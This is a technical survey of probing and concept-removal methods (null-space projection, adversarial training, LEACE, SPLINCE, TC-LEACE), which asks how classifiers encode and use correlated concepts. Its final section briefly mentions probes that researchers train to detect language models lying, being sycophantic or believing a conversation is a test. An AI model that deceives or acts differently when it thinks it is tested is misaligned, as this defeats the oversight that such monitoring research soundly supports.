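Ravichander and colleagues correctly conclude that models encode properties their task doesn't require, but the task may not have taught the encoder anything about tense. Random word vectors still distinguish one word from another, and their sum retains a good deal about which words a sentence contains. A probe could use that information to predict tense, for example by learning that "yesterday" tends to accompany a past tense. Comparing with an untrained encoder would help to separate what training added from what the architecture preserves of its input. Several such comparisons have found that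 even random features carry significant information, as Belinkov notes.

Training can even reduce how much a model encodes a concept. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies and measured how easily a probe could extract the person's gender. Their measure, compression, is higher when gender is easier to extract. Compression was 5.61 for a randomly initialised RoBERTa, 10.12 after pretraining and 4.12 after fine-tuning on the task. A probe can extract gender even from the random network because biographies are full of words like "he" and "she", and the network's representations retain information about them.

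### A letter that has nothing to do with the task

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task with no pretrained vectors and no labelling errors. The premise and hypothesis are strings of letters, and the hypothesis follows from the premise if both begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. So *ab* follows from *a*, but *ba* does not. The concept is whether a string contains the letter *c*, which they inserted at a random position after the first letter, in four different ways. They trained a BiLSTM on 20,000 pairs of each kind:

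| Dataset | Strings that received a *c* | Probe accuracy for *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of all strings | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | premises beginning with *a* | 93.6% |
| Partial | premises and hypotheses beginning with *a* | 91.1% |
| Full | both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | 100% |

Task accuracy was 100% in every case. In the noise dataset, *c* doesn't help with the task, yet the probe detected it with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. This was almost as high as in the partial dataset, where *c* could substitute for the first letter. The two probe accuracies alone therefore don't show which model could use *c* for the task.

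In the noise dataset, *c* varies independently of the answer, so the experiment is evidence about concepts that are present but don't help predict the answer. It is only indirect evidence about concepts held constant.

When Ravichander and colleagues varied the BiLSTM's representation size from 10 to 600 units, task accuracy stayed about the same, but the smaller representations retained less information about *c*. Larger probes did not reliably recover more of this information.

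They also tried to remove *c* by training the encoder so that a second classifier, itself trained to detect *c*, would fail. On the noise dataset, this second classifier did no better than guessing. But a new probe, trained afterwards on the same representations, was at least 94.5% accurate at all six strengths of the method they tried, compared with 90.3% without any attempt at removal. The encoder had learned to prevent one particular classifier from detecting *c*, but the representations still contained the information.

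### Why training leaves useless information in place

Take a linear classifier that computes the score s = w · z from the representation z. The loss L depends on z only through s, so its gradient is

∂L/∂z = (∂L/∂s) · w

The gradient of the task loss with respect to z always points along w. If z has 200 dimensions, the gradient has no component in the 199 directions at right angles to w. Information the encoder records in those directions can remain unless something else changes it, such as a penalty on large weights or an update to weights that the encoder also uses for the task.

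Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, calls a representation sufficient if some classifier can make the best possible predictions from it, and minimal if it also contains nothing those predictions don't need. Adding an irrelevant number to a sufficient representation leaves it sufficient, so a model can reach the best possible accuracy with a representation that is far from minimal.

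Sevetlidis's experiments with photographs of plants and animals agree with what Ravichander and colleagues found about size and pretraining. He trained a pretrained image network to recognise 40 biological families and probed it for the 277 species within them. Before the family training, the species probe was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a random network. After the training, it was right 42.9% of the time with a representation of 512 numbers and 31.5% with 64. Most of the species information that the family task didn't need was therefore present before that training, and the wider representation kept more of it.

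### A clean classifier on an unclean representation

To test how subsampling affects a transformer, Orgad and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many men as women, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest. Gender still varies in such a sample, but it no longer helps to predict the occupation. To measure bias, they calculated how much better the model recognised each occupation for one gender than for the other, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.32. Compression fell from 4.12 to 3.57, which was not a significant change.

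They then froze the encoder and retrained only the final layer on the original unbalanced data, and the correlation went back up to 0.70. Another measure, which compares the true occupations of men and women who receive the same prediction, stayed low, so not all of the bias returned. Subsampling also reduced bias when they trained only a final layer on top of a RoBERTa they hadn't fine-tuned, where the representation can't have changed.

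Encoding the concept may not harm the accuracy estimate, because accuracy depends on what the final layer does with the representation. But it matters when someone reuses the encoder, because a new classifier built on a clean classifier's encoder can still access the concept, and may well use it if the concept is correlated with the new task.

Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found hardly any information about negation when κ was 0.5. This may be partly because they probed the vector that goes straight into the final layer, whereas Ravichander and colleagues probed sentence vectors that still had to pass through further layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since Orgad and colleagues also probed the vector just before the final layer and found plenty of information about gender. How much information about an unhelpful concept remains seems to depend on the concept, the model and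 the length of training, so it has to be measured each time.

### Newer tests, with transformers

Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, has since compared sequence models, including transformers, that differ only in what they were trained to predict. The inputs are strings of two kinds of brackets. One group learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned to predict how many brackets were open. Jiang probed both groups for the bracket type, on examples chosen so that neither bracket counts nor the last four symbols could be used to predict it.

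Small four-layer models trained on the count showed almost no trace of the type. Probe accuracy for the type never exceeded 57%, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 100% in the last layer of models trained on the type itself. This looks like the opposite of the result with the letter *c*. A plausible explanation is that *c* is visible in the input, whereas a model has to work out which bracket is still open, and a model trained from scratch to count does not need to.

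The small-model result did not hold in two language models with 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia and Mamba, where the probe predicted the type with 84% to 87% accuracy. The probe was about as accurate before any fine-tuning, so the information probably came from pretraining. RoBERTa is also pretrained, and negation words are visible in its input, so one would expect it to encode them.

Jiang also trained models to distinguish two classes of brackets, which together covered four types, and probed for the exact type. The probe was right up to 59% of the time for a transformer and 51% for a small Mamba model, compared with 25% for random guessing. A probe that could read only the class and guessed the type within it would be right half the time, so against that baseline the transformer kept a little detail about type and the Mamba model perhaps none. Jiang instead interprets the results as evidence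 that much of the fine detail survives.

### Encoding and use

A model encodes a concept if a probe can predict the concept from the model's representation. A model can encode a concept without using it, in which case changing that information would not change the model's output.

*The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) studies how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. Probes can predict whether the subject is singular or plural from the vector of any word in the sentence. Interventions on these vectors showed that BERT used the information only in the vectors of the subject and of words that agree with it. The probing measures tried in the paper could not distinguish these words from the rest.

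How strongly a model encodes a feature is also a poor guide to how much that feature matters to the model's task. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to compute two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It got both right on new data, but the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. Someone who looked for the features that explain the most variance would easily miss the hard one, though computing it was half of the network's task.

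Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, will answer "true" or "false". They split the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing a larger set of 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Part of this gap is to be expected, because they chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. Still, features closely aligned with the probe often had little effect on the model's answers.

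The obvious way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it and see how the output changes, but this can mislead in both directions. If the output gets worse, the removal may have damaged something else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed information about grammatical dependencies from BERT with an older method that deletes hundreds of directions. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%, but this is not strong evidence that BERT uses the information, because deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 5%. A more precise method lowered accuracy to 79%, while its random control left accuracy at 94%, which is much better evidence of use.

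If the output stays the same, the removal may have been incomplete. Jiang gives the example of a representation that contains the same label twice, h = (y, y). If a probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy disables the probe but doesn't affect a model that uses the second, and a new probe trained on what is left is as accurate as the old one. In Jiang's bracket and parity experiments, new probes recovered the original accuracy after he deleted the first probe's direction. When he instead deleted directions until linear probes failed, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size.

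## Measuring reliance on the concept and testing removal methods

A clean classifier is a standard for judging other classifiers. Kumar and colleagues used one to score how much a classifier relies on the concept and to test methods meant to remove a concept from a representation.

### The spuriousness score

The spuriousness score of a classifier f is

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(S_min) / Acc_clean(S_min)|

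Acc_f(S_min) is f's accuracy on the minority group, where following the correlation leads to the wrong answer. Acc_clean(S_min) is the clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If f gets 60% right and the clean classifier gets 80%, the score is |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25. If f gets 90% right instead, the score is 0.125, even though f may simply be the better classifier, for example because it was trained on more data.

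A classifier can also reach 90% by treating negation words as evidence against a contradiction, which makes it do well on the minority group and badly on the majority group. Some removal methods produce this kind of classifier, and because the score uses an absolute value, it gets the same score as a harmless one. Accuracy on the majority group distinguishes the two.

Low accuracy on the minority group can also have causes other than reliance on the concept. A classifier that always answers "no contradiction" doesn't use negation at all, but it gets only half of an evenly split minority group right. If the clean accuracy is 80%, its score is 0.375, which is worse than the 0.25 above.

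Any error in the estimate of clean accuracy also carries over into the score. In the small model with one task feature and κ = 0.9, the best classifier that ignores the concept gets 84% of the minority group right, but training on a skewed constant-concept sample gave an estimate of 65% for this accuracy. With that estimate, the classifier that ignores the concept scores |1 − 84/65| = 0.29. A classifier trained on all the data, which uses the concept as much as the correlation justifies, gets 46% right and also scores 0.29.

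The score also depends on the share of the minority group with the concept value absent from the clean classifier's training data. This share is half if the group is evenly split, but only 6% in the original MultiNLI data. The same two classifiers can therefore produce different scores on two test sets with the same κ. Reporting both classifiers' accuracy in each of the four groups would avoid most of these problems, but small groups would still have sampling error.

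### Checking the score against edited sentences

In the synthetic task, where the concept is sentence length, Kumar and colleagues could change the concept directly by adding or removing the ten copies of "pad". They measured how much this changed the classifier's predicted probability (ΔProb). Computing ΔProb doesn't require a clean classifier or a minority group, so it can serve as a check on ψ.

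They compared the two measures on classifiers trained with an adversarial removal method, after flipping some of the labels at random. With 10% of labels flipped, the correlation between ψ and ΔProb was 0.83 (p = 0.04), and with 30% flipped it was 0.95 (p = 0.003). With no flipped labels, both measures stayed close to zero.

These p-values imply that each correlation was computed from about six points, probably one for each value of κ. With six points, a 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.98. Two measures that both rise with κ will also correlate even if they disagree about particular classifiers. These two must disagree in some cases, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has a ΔProb of zero but, in the example above, a ψ of 0.375. The check supports using ψ to rank similar classifiers on one artificial task, but it doesn't validate ψ for RoBERTa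 on real text.

### Giving a removal method nothing to remove

When a removal method changes a classifier that uses the concept, it is hard to tell which of the changes are improvements. With a clean classifier, the right outcome is clear in advance. There is nothing to remove, so the classifier shouldn't lose accuracy, and it certainly shouldn't start using the concept. Kumar and colleagues propose this as a sanity check for any removal method:

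1. Train a clean classifier on examples that share one concept value.
2. Apply the removal method to its representation, using data in which the task and concept labels are correlated.
3. Compare accuracy and reliance on the concept before and after.

A removal method that does nothing passes the check, so the check needs to be paired with a test on a classifier that does use the concept. Measuring the "clean" classifier's reliance before removal is also useful, because a classifier can react to a concept that never varied in its training data.

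They drew 10,000 examples each from MultiNLI and the two Twitter datasets and kept a fifth for testing. The synthetic dataset had 1,000 sentences. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the real datasets and repeated the experiments with BERT. For the synthetic dataset, they used sums of GloVe vectors. They ran each setting with three random seeds and varied κ in the data given to the removal method.

### Null-space projection

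Null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the concept and deletes the direction that the probe uses. If the probe's weight vector w has length 1, each representation z becomes

z − (w · z) w

The method then trains a new probe on what is left and deletes its direction too, usually repeating these steps until no linear probe can detect the concept.

However, w may point partly towards the task features. In the four-point example, the maximum-margin probe for the concept gave equal weight to the task feature, m, and the concept feature, p. Deleting the probe's direction changes the task feature from m to (m − p)/2. A clean task classifier, which uses only the sign of the task feature, now gives the concept as much weight as the task, with the opposite sign. An example with m = 1 and p = 3 gets the value −1, so the classifier's answer flips. A second projection deletes the only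 remaining direction, so every example becomes zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the probe uses both kinds of features. The first projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo the mixing.

The experiments showed the same two stages. On the synthetic data, the clean classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and fell faster at higher κ. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every κ except 0.5. On the Twitter datasets, it ended below 60%, again except at κ = 0.5. These exceptions suggest that the damage came from the correlation and not from deleting so many directions.

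Someone using null-space projection would probably stop before accuracy collapsed, and its inventors recommend stopping when task accuracy starts to drop. On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about six projections. By then, ΔProb was about 25%, meaning that lengthening a sentence changed the predicted probability by that much on average. This was higher than for the original classifier, so stopping early left a classifier that was still accurate but relied more on the concept.

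In these experiments the task classifier stayed frozen during the removal. This is right for studying an existing model, but someone who wants a fairer classifier would normally retrain the final layer afterwards. When Kumar and colleagues retrained it after every projection, the damage was smaller. Accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8, and on the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, ΔProb was about 10% when accuracy first dropped.

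The check is unfavorable to null-space projection in one respect, because the clean MultiNLI classifier encoded hardly any information about negation, which left the probe with little but the task features to find. If a classifier encoded the concept strongly, the first probe could use the concept's own features, and the damage might be smaller. But people who apply a removal method usually don't know how strongly their classifier encodes the concept, and they can't determine this from a successful probe.

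### Adversarial training

Adversarial removal is the method that Ravichander and colleagues tried on the letter *c*. While a probe learns to predict the concept, the encoder minimises

L_task − λ · L_concept

where the two terms are the losses of the task classifier and the probe. The number λ sets how much hindering the probe counts.

When the task and concept labels are correlated, it isn't clear how low the probe's accuracy must fall to show that the concept is gone. Even if a representation contains only perfect task features, a probe can predict the concept with accuracy κ by predicting the task label. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that rose with κ, which might mean that the encoder had removed the concept or had only made it noisier. Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps some of the concept can leave the probe with the same accuracy as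 one that removes it, while giving the task classifier a larger margin. Training then favors the encoder that keeps some of the concept, for the same reason that a maximum-margin classifier uses a correlated feature it doesn't need.

They tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2 and reported the ones that worked best. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered ψ compared with standard training at every κ, but never close to zero. On the Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. On the synthetic data with flipped labels, standard training gave a score of zero and adversarial training a positive one. (Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced this effect.)

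For the sanity check, they first trained a clean classifier and then continued with adversarial training on correlated data. The classifier began to use the concept on both datasets, MultiNLI and the synthetic one. On MultiNLI, the adversary may not have caused all of the increase in ψ, because the continued training also taught the task on correlated examples, and standard training on such examples leads to an even higher ψ. The synthetic result is better evidence against the method, since standard training on the same kind of data left ψ at zero.

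In this last experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained the clean classifiers on data with κ = 0.5, in which the concept varies but is unrelated to the task, rather than on constant-concept samples. They wanted to follow ψ throughout training, and ψ can't be calculated on a dataset with one concept value, which has no majority and minority groups. A separate test set containing all four groups would have solved this, and they needed one anyway to calculate Acc_clean(S_min). The substitution is probably harmless here, because the scores were low before the adversarial training began. But κ = 0.5 doesn't guarantee a clean classifier, as the four-point example shows, so the scores still have to be measured.

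### Consequences for amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tests which properties BERT uses by removing a property with null-space projection and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this test would wrongly identify a clean classifier as using the concept, because null-space projection can reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance.

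One reply is to use a better removal method and stricter controls. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that null-space projection, the older method, did less damage than random deletions in two of their three cases, including the BERT experiment. This never happened with LEACE or with mean projection, which deletes the direction between the average representations of the two concept groups. They also gave the modified models the true value of the removed property, which should restore performance if the removal took out only that property. In all three cases, performance recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after null-space projection.

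These controls help catch careless removal, but they probably don't catch the problem of correlated labels. If a method deletes the task features of a clean classifier, it will do much more damage than random deletions, which wrongly suggests that the classifier used the concept. Giving back the concept label may not expose the mistake either, because on data with κ = 0.9, a retrained classifier can reach 90% accuracy by copying that label.

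Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, offer a different defence. They argue that the worst problems affect methods that remove a property, and that it is better to change the property to its opposite, for example from singular to plural. They tested both kinds on BERT, in a task where the verb has to agree with its subject and another noun stands in between. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the subject's number, and selectivity how little it changes the other noun's number. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. To measure them fairly, Canby and colleagues trained separate probes on a subsample in which the two nouns' numbers are independent. The results for BERT's final layer were:

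| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | reverses, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverses, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep does better than the removal methods only on completeness. It does slightly worse at leaving other features undamaged, which is the concern with correlated labels. This isn't surprising, because it uses the same probes as INLP and so the same directions. Completeness is also hard to compare between AlterRep and the removal methods. As Canby and colleagues point out, a probe trained on ordinary sentences was given no examples of nouns that are neither singular nor plural, so its output after a removal may not mean much.

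They also object that earlier critics showed only that a model can be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, which is little evidence about an existing model. This isn't true of the main null-space experiments, where the task classifier stayed frozen.

### LEACE and SPLINCE

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that other probe-based methods would fail in similar ways. *LEACE* (2023), the most widely used later method, doesn't train a probe. It gives a formula for the smallest change to a representation that makes its covariance with the concept label zero. The average representation is then the same in both concept groups, and no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness.

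The formula doesn't involve the task label, and this causes trouble when the labels are correlated. Suppose that the task feature m is normally distributed around +1 or −1, depending on the task label, with standard deviation 1. A second feature equals the concept label, y_p. Both labels are evenly split and κ is 0.9. Among examples with the concept, the average of m is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8, and among the rest it is −0.8. To make these averages equal, LEACE replaces m with

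m − 0.8 · y_p

A clean classifier that predicts the sign of m now receives a number centred 0.2 from the boundary in the majority group and 1.8 from it in the minority group:

| Frozen clean classifier | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before LEACE | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| After LEACE | 57.9% | 96.4% | 0.15 |

So LEACE fails the sanity check in this example. The classifier ignored the concept before LEACE and uses it in reverse afterward. Its minority accuracy goes up, so someone who measured only minority accuracy would think the removal had worked. The result would be worse if the representation had no concept feature. The concept groups would then differ only by the difference between the task classes, which LEACE would delete completely.

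In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) try to prevent this loss of task information. Their method, SPLINCE, also makes the covariance with the concept zero, but leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors from biographies, removed gender from its representations, and retrained the final layer with a penalty on large weights. As the correlation between profession and gender grew, SPLINCE kept more accuracy than LEACE, both overall and in the worst group.

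They also prove that this advantage depends on the penalty. Retraining the final layer without one leads to identical predictions after LEACE and SPLINCE, because both delete the same direction and differ only in how they transform what remains. In the two-feature example, even the frozen classifier makes the same predictions after either method, because SPLINCE only multiplies m − 0.8 · y_p by a constant that doesn't change its sign.

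When the final layer is frozen and there are many dimensions, the choice between LEACE and SPLINCE can matter. Holsteg and colleagues tried to stop three Llama models from using stereotypes when choosing between "he" and "she", while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". For Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. This multiplier fell to 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. Since 1 would mean no influence, both methods slightly overshot. The multiplier for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE, so keeping a covariance fixed evidently doesn't keep a model's behaviour fixed.

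### Why guarded representations fail the check

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that explains these failures, although they don't discuss the sanity check. If the task and concept labels are correlated and the representation is linearly guarded, a linear score whose average depends only on the task label cannot separate the task classes on average.

In the ideal case, a clean classifier's score has exactly these two properties. Any method that achieves linear guardedness on correlated data must therefore either make the classifier useless or make its score depend on the concept. This conflict comes from the goal itself, so no change of formula can avoid it. The conflict disappears if the task and concept labels are independent in the data used to fit the method. In the example, the average of m would then be the same in both concept groups, and LEACE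 would leave m unchanged.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A hospital that shares representations of X-rays may want to prevent anyone from inferring a patient's treatment from them, in which case it makes sense to remove task features that reveal the treatment. If the aim is a classifier that ignores the concept, removing those features is a mistake.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages of the concept groups within each task class. In the two-feature example, m has the same average with and without the concept once the task label is fixed, so TC-LEACE leaves m unchanged and the clean classifier still works. But the representation still predicts the concept to the extent that the task label does.

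They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the concept is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A collapsed lung is visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They retrained a linear classifier after each removal and measured how often it ranked an image with a collapsed lung above one without, where guessing gives 0.5:

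| Images compared | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Only those without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube, against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

After LEACE, the classifier did worst on the cases that follow the correlation, as in the example. SPLINCE gave nearly the same results as LEACE. The middle row is the closest to a test at a constant concept value, and there TC-LEACE lost less than half as much as LEACE. This still isn't the sanity check, because the original classifier probably used the tube, and retraining can hide damage that a frozen classifier would show.

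TC-LEACE needs enough examples of every combination of labels. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, so its estimate of the direction to remove in that class is rough. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE improved on LEACE mainly where the attributes were strongly correlated. It did slightly worse where they were nearly independent, perhaps because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. The overall improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

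### Nonlinear methods

Linear guardedness doesn't stop a nonlinear classifier from detecting the concept. In the X-ray experiment, a small neural network could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, about equally well after LEACE and TC-LEACE. It also lost little accuracy in predicting the diagnosis after either method.

Newer methods are designed to make the whole representation independent of the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, do this in small steps and record how much task accuracy is lost at each step. The loss is smaller for representations from more capable models, which keep different properties better separated.

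Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce output that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from that output and the concept label. If both succeed perfectly, the encoder has removed the concept and nothing else. But the proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. If it isn't, they note, the encoder can't both remove the concept perfectly and preserve the rest perfectly. In their simulations, a weak dependence did only slight damage.

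A nonlinear version of He and colleagues' result applies to both methods. If the task and concept labels are correlated and the representation is fully independent of the concept, any score computed from the representation that carries information about the task must also depend on the concept among examples with the same task label. A stronger removal method therefore doesn't avoid this dependence unless it learns from data in which the labels are no longer correlated.

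## Swapping the labels to train a clean probe

Null-space projection damages a clean classifier because its probe uses task features as well as concept features. Subsampling can protect a probe much as it protects a classifier, with the two labels swapped. The concept label becomes the target and the task label becomes the property to avoid, so the probe trains only on examples that share one task label. Kumar and colleagues judge other probes against one trained this way, which is called a clean probe.

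### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the representation z of every example.
2. Choose one task label, such as "contradiction", and keep only the examples that have it.
3. Train the probe to predict the concept label, here the presence of a negation word.
4. Test the probe on held-out examples with both task labels.

If every training example is a contradiction, the probe can't improve its predictions of negation by working out which pairs are contradictions.

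The choice of task label affects how much data is left. In the 206,175-pair MultiNLI split, a negation word appears in 11,158 contradictions and 3,513 other pairs. If half the pairs under each label must contain negation, the probe could learn from 22,316 contradictions but only 7,026 non-contradictions.

If the numbers of examples with and without the concept are unequal, the probe learns an offset, as the main classifier does, and part of that offset can end up in the weight on a task feature that never varied in the sample. Only 16% of the contradictions contain a negation word, so a probe trained on them needs an offset of ln(11,158/57,498), or about −1.6. The probe may then predict negation more readily in non-contradictions, the opposite of the correlation in the data. A probe trained on non-contradictions may do the reverse. Equal numbers or centring help here too.

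However, the task features can still vary when the task label is constant. Some contradictions are more obvious than others, and the task features probably reflect this. If contradictions with negation words are more obvious or less obvious on average than those without, a probe trained only on contradictions can still use the task features to predict negation.

### The probe spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues extend the spuriousness score ψ to probes in their Definition E.1. The formula is the same, but both accuracies are now for predicting the concept label, and a clean probe replaces the clean classifier. The minority group is still the examples whose task and concept labels disagree, since swapping the target doesn't change which examples those are.

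A probe that copies the task label is wrong on every minority example, so its score is 1. A probe that guesses at random scores 0 if the clean probe also does no better than chance. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the representation contains the concept, and readers also need the clean probe's accuracy to interpret it. The score also has the same weaknesses as the version for main classifiers, such as penalizing unusually high minority accuracy.

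### Fixing the concept or fixing the task label

Training a probe only on examples with one task label leaves the model unchanged and tests whether its representation contains information about the concept beyond what can be inferred from the task label. This is easy to confuse with training the model itself only on examples with one concept value, which produces a different model and shows what a model learns when the concept can't help it predict the task label.

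The two can be combined, which makes four experiments:

| | Probe trained on both task labels | Probe trained on one task label |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all the data | Can anything in this representation predict the concept? | Does this representation contain the concept in addition to the task? |
| Model trained on one concept value | Can anything in the representation predict a concept the model had no use for? | Does a model encode a concept it had no use for? |

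When the labels are correlated, only the experiments in the right-hand column can separate the concept from the task. A clean model doesn't guarantee a clean probe, because the model still has task features, and these predict the concept in correlated data. None of the four experiments shows whether the model uses the concept.

### Probing a clean classifier

In the lower left experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for negation starts at about 50% and rises with κ. They got the same result with the synthetic sentences in their Appendix F.1. In another experiment, where the representation did contain the concept, the probe was right about 94.5% of the time at κ = 0.5, and its accuracy still rose with κ.

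A short calculation explains the first pattern. Suppose that the representation contains no information about the concept, and that the probe predicts the task label correctly with probability a in every group. It then reports the concept value that usually goes with that task label. In the majority group it is right when its task prediction is right, and in the minority group when its task prediction is wrong:

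accuracy = κ · a + (1 − κ) · (1 − a)

At κ = 0.5, the accuracy is 50% for any value of a. If the task features are perfect, a is 1 and the accuracy equals κ. With a = 0.9 and κ = 0.9, it is 82%.

The second pattern is harder to notice in practice, because the probe does detect the concept and looks slightly better as the correlation grows. Take a concept feature that is normally distributed around +1.6 or −1.6 with standard deviation 1, which by itself gives 94.5% accuracy. Add a perfect task feature and set κ to 0.9. The most accurate probe now adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of whichever concept value usually accompanies the task label. The table compares it with a clean probe, and with a probe of a representation that contains only the task:

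| Probe, κ = 0.9 | Overall accuracy | Minority accuracy | Clean probe's minority accuracy | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task feature only | 90% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Concept and task features | 97% | 82% | 94.5% | 0.13 |
| Clean probe, same representation | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0 |

The middle probe has the highest overall accuracy, but it misses the concept more than three times as often in the minority group as the clean probe does. In the experiments, ψ also rose with κ in every setting. During null-space projection on the synthetic data, the probe's score came close to 1 in the early rounds at every κ, as expected if each projection further mixed the two kinds of features.

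Features that accompany a concept can account for much of a probe's accuracy, even when nobody has recorded a second label for them. *Probing the Probes* trained probes to recognise 148 kinds of objects from the activations of an image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. It then trained a second set of probes, using as positive examples images without the object that the first probes had misclassified as containing it. The second probes were never trained on an image of the object, but they recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Some of this similarity is built in, because the first probes' errors supplied the second probes' positive examples, but most of an ordinary probe's advantage over guessing could be obtained without training on the object.

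### Why the probes found so little at κ = 0.5

The 50% result conflicts with Ravichander and colleagues' finding that models encode properties their task doesn't need. The studies probe vectors at different depths and differ in several other ways that could explain the conflict.

**Probe type.** Kumar and colleagues used linear probes, while Ravichander and colleagues used a small neural network, which can also find information that a linear boundary cannot separate. This difference is probably not the main reason, since larger probes did not reliably recover more information in the experiment with the letter *c*.

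In the null-space experiments on MultiNLI, where the first probe was also at about 50%, Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001. With 8,000 examples in batches of 32, that is 250 updates. If they used Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so a weight would move no more than about 0.0025 in total. A linear layer on RoBERTa's 768 numbers normally starts with random weights between -0.036 and 0.036. A probe trained this briefly could easily miss a concept that shifts only a few of those numbers, though it can detect something that shifts hundreds of them together, as the task probably does after fine-tuning.

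Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a task may remove more information about the concept than training a BiLSTM does. But transformers can differ in how much they keep. Orgad and colleagues' RoBERTa kept information about gender, while Jiang's small models kept almost none about the bracket type.

Negation may produce a weaker signal than gender or tense. Many words in a biography indicate gender, and tense marks the main verb of every sentence, but negation, as defined here, depends on whether one of four words appears anywhere in the hypothesis.

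Short training is the most worrying explanation, since it would mean the representation contained negation all along. It is also the easiest to test, by training the probe until its loss stops falling and running the same probe on RoBERTa before fine-tuning. If the probe failed to detect negation even there, the problem would probably be the probe itself.

The synthetic result needs a different explanation. Those probes trained for longer and at a much higher learning rate, at least in the null-space experiments. The concept should also have been very easy to spot, since ten extra copies of "pad" greatly change the sum of the word vectors. In Appendix F.1, that sum passed through a 50-unit hidden layer trained only on sentences of one length, and it is surprising that no usable trace of the padding survived. Until someone explains this, the 50% result is better evidence about these probes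 than about what clean classifiers encode in general.

### When no subsample can separate the labels

Researchers train probes on language models to detect lying, sycophancy or the belief that a conversation is a test. They often have to produce the positive and negative examples in different ways, which makes the target concept coincide completely with a nuisance concept. In this case, κ = 1 and all the examples with the same nuisance value also have the same target value, so there are no examples left to train a clean probe on.

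An experiment from August 2026 measured what classifiers learn in this situation. It used 37 text features, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, hedged or confident, and truthful or false. For each pair of features, language models wrote passages on shared topics with all four combinations of values, and a second model checked the labels. A classifier then trained on only two of the combinations. For example, it might learn to separate Spanish code from English prose and then be tested on Spanish prose and English code. Its answers on the test passages showed which feature it had learned.

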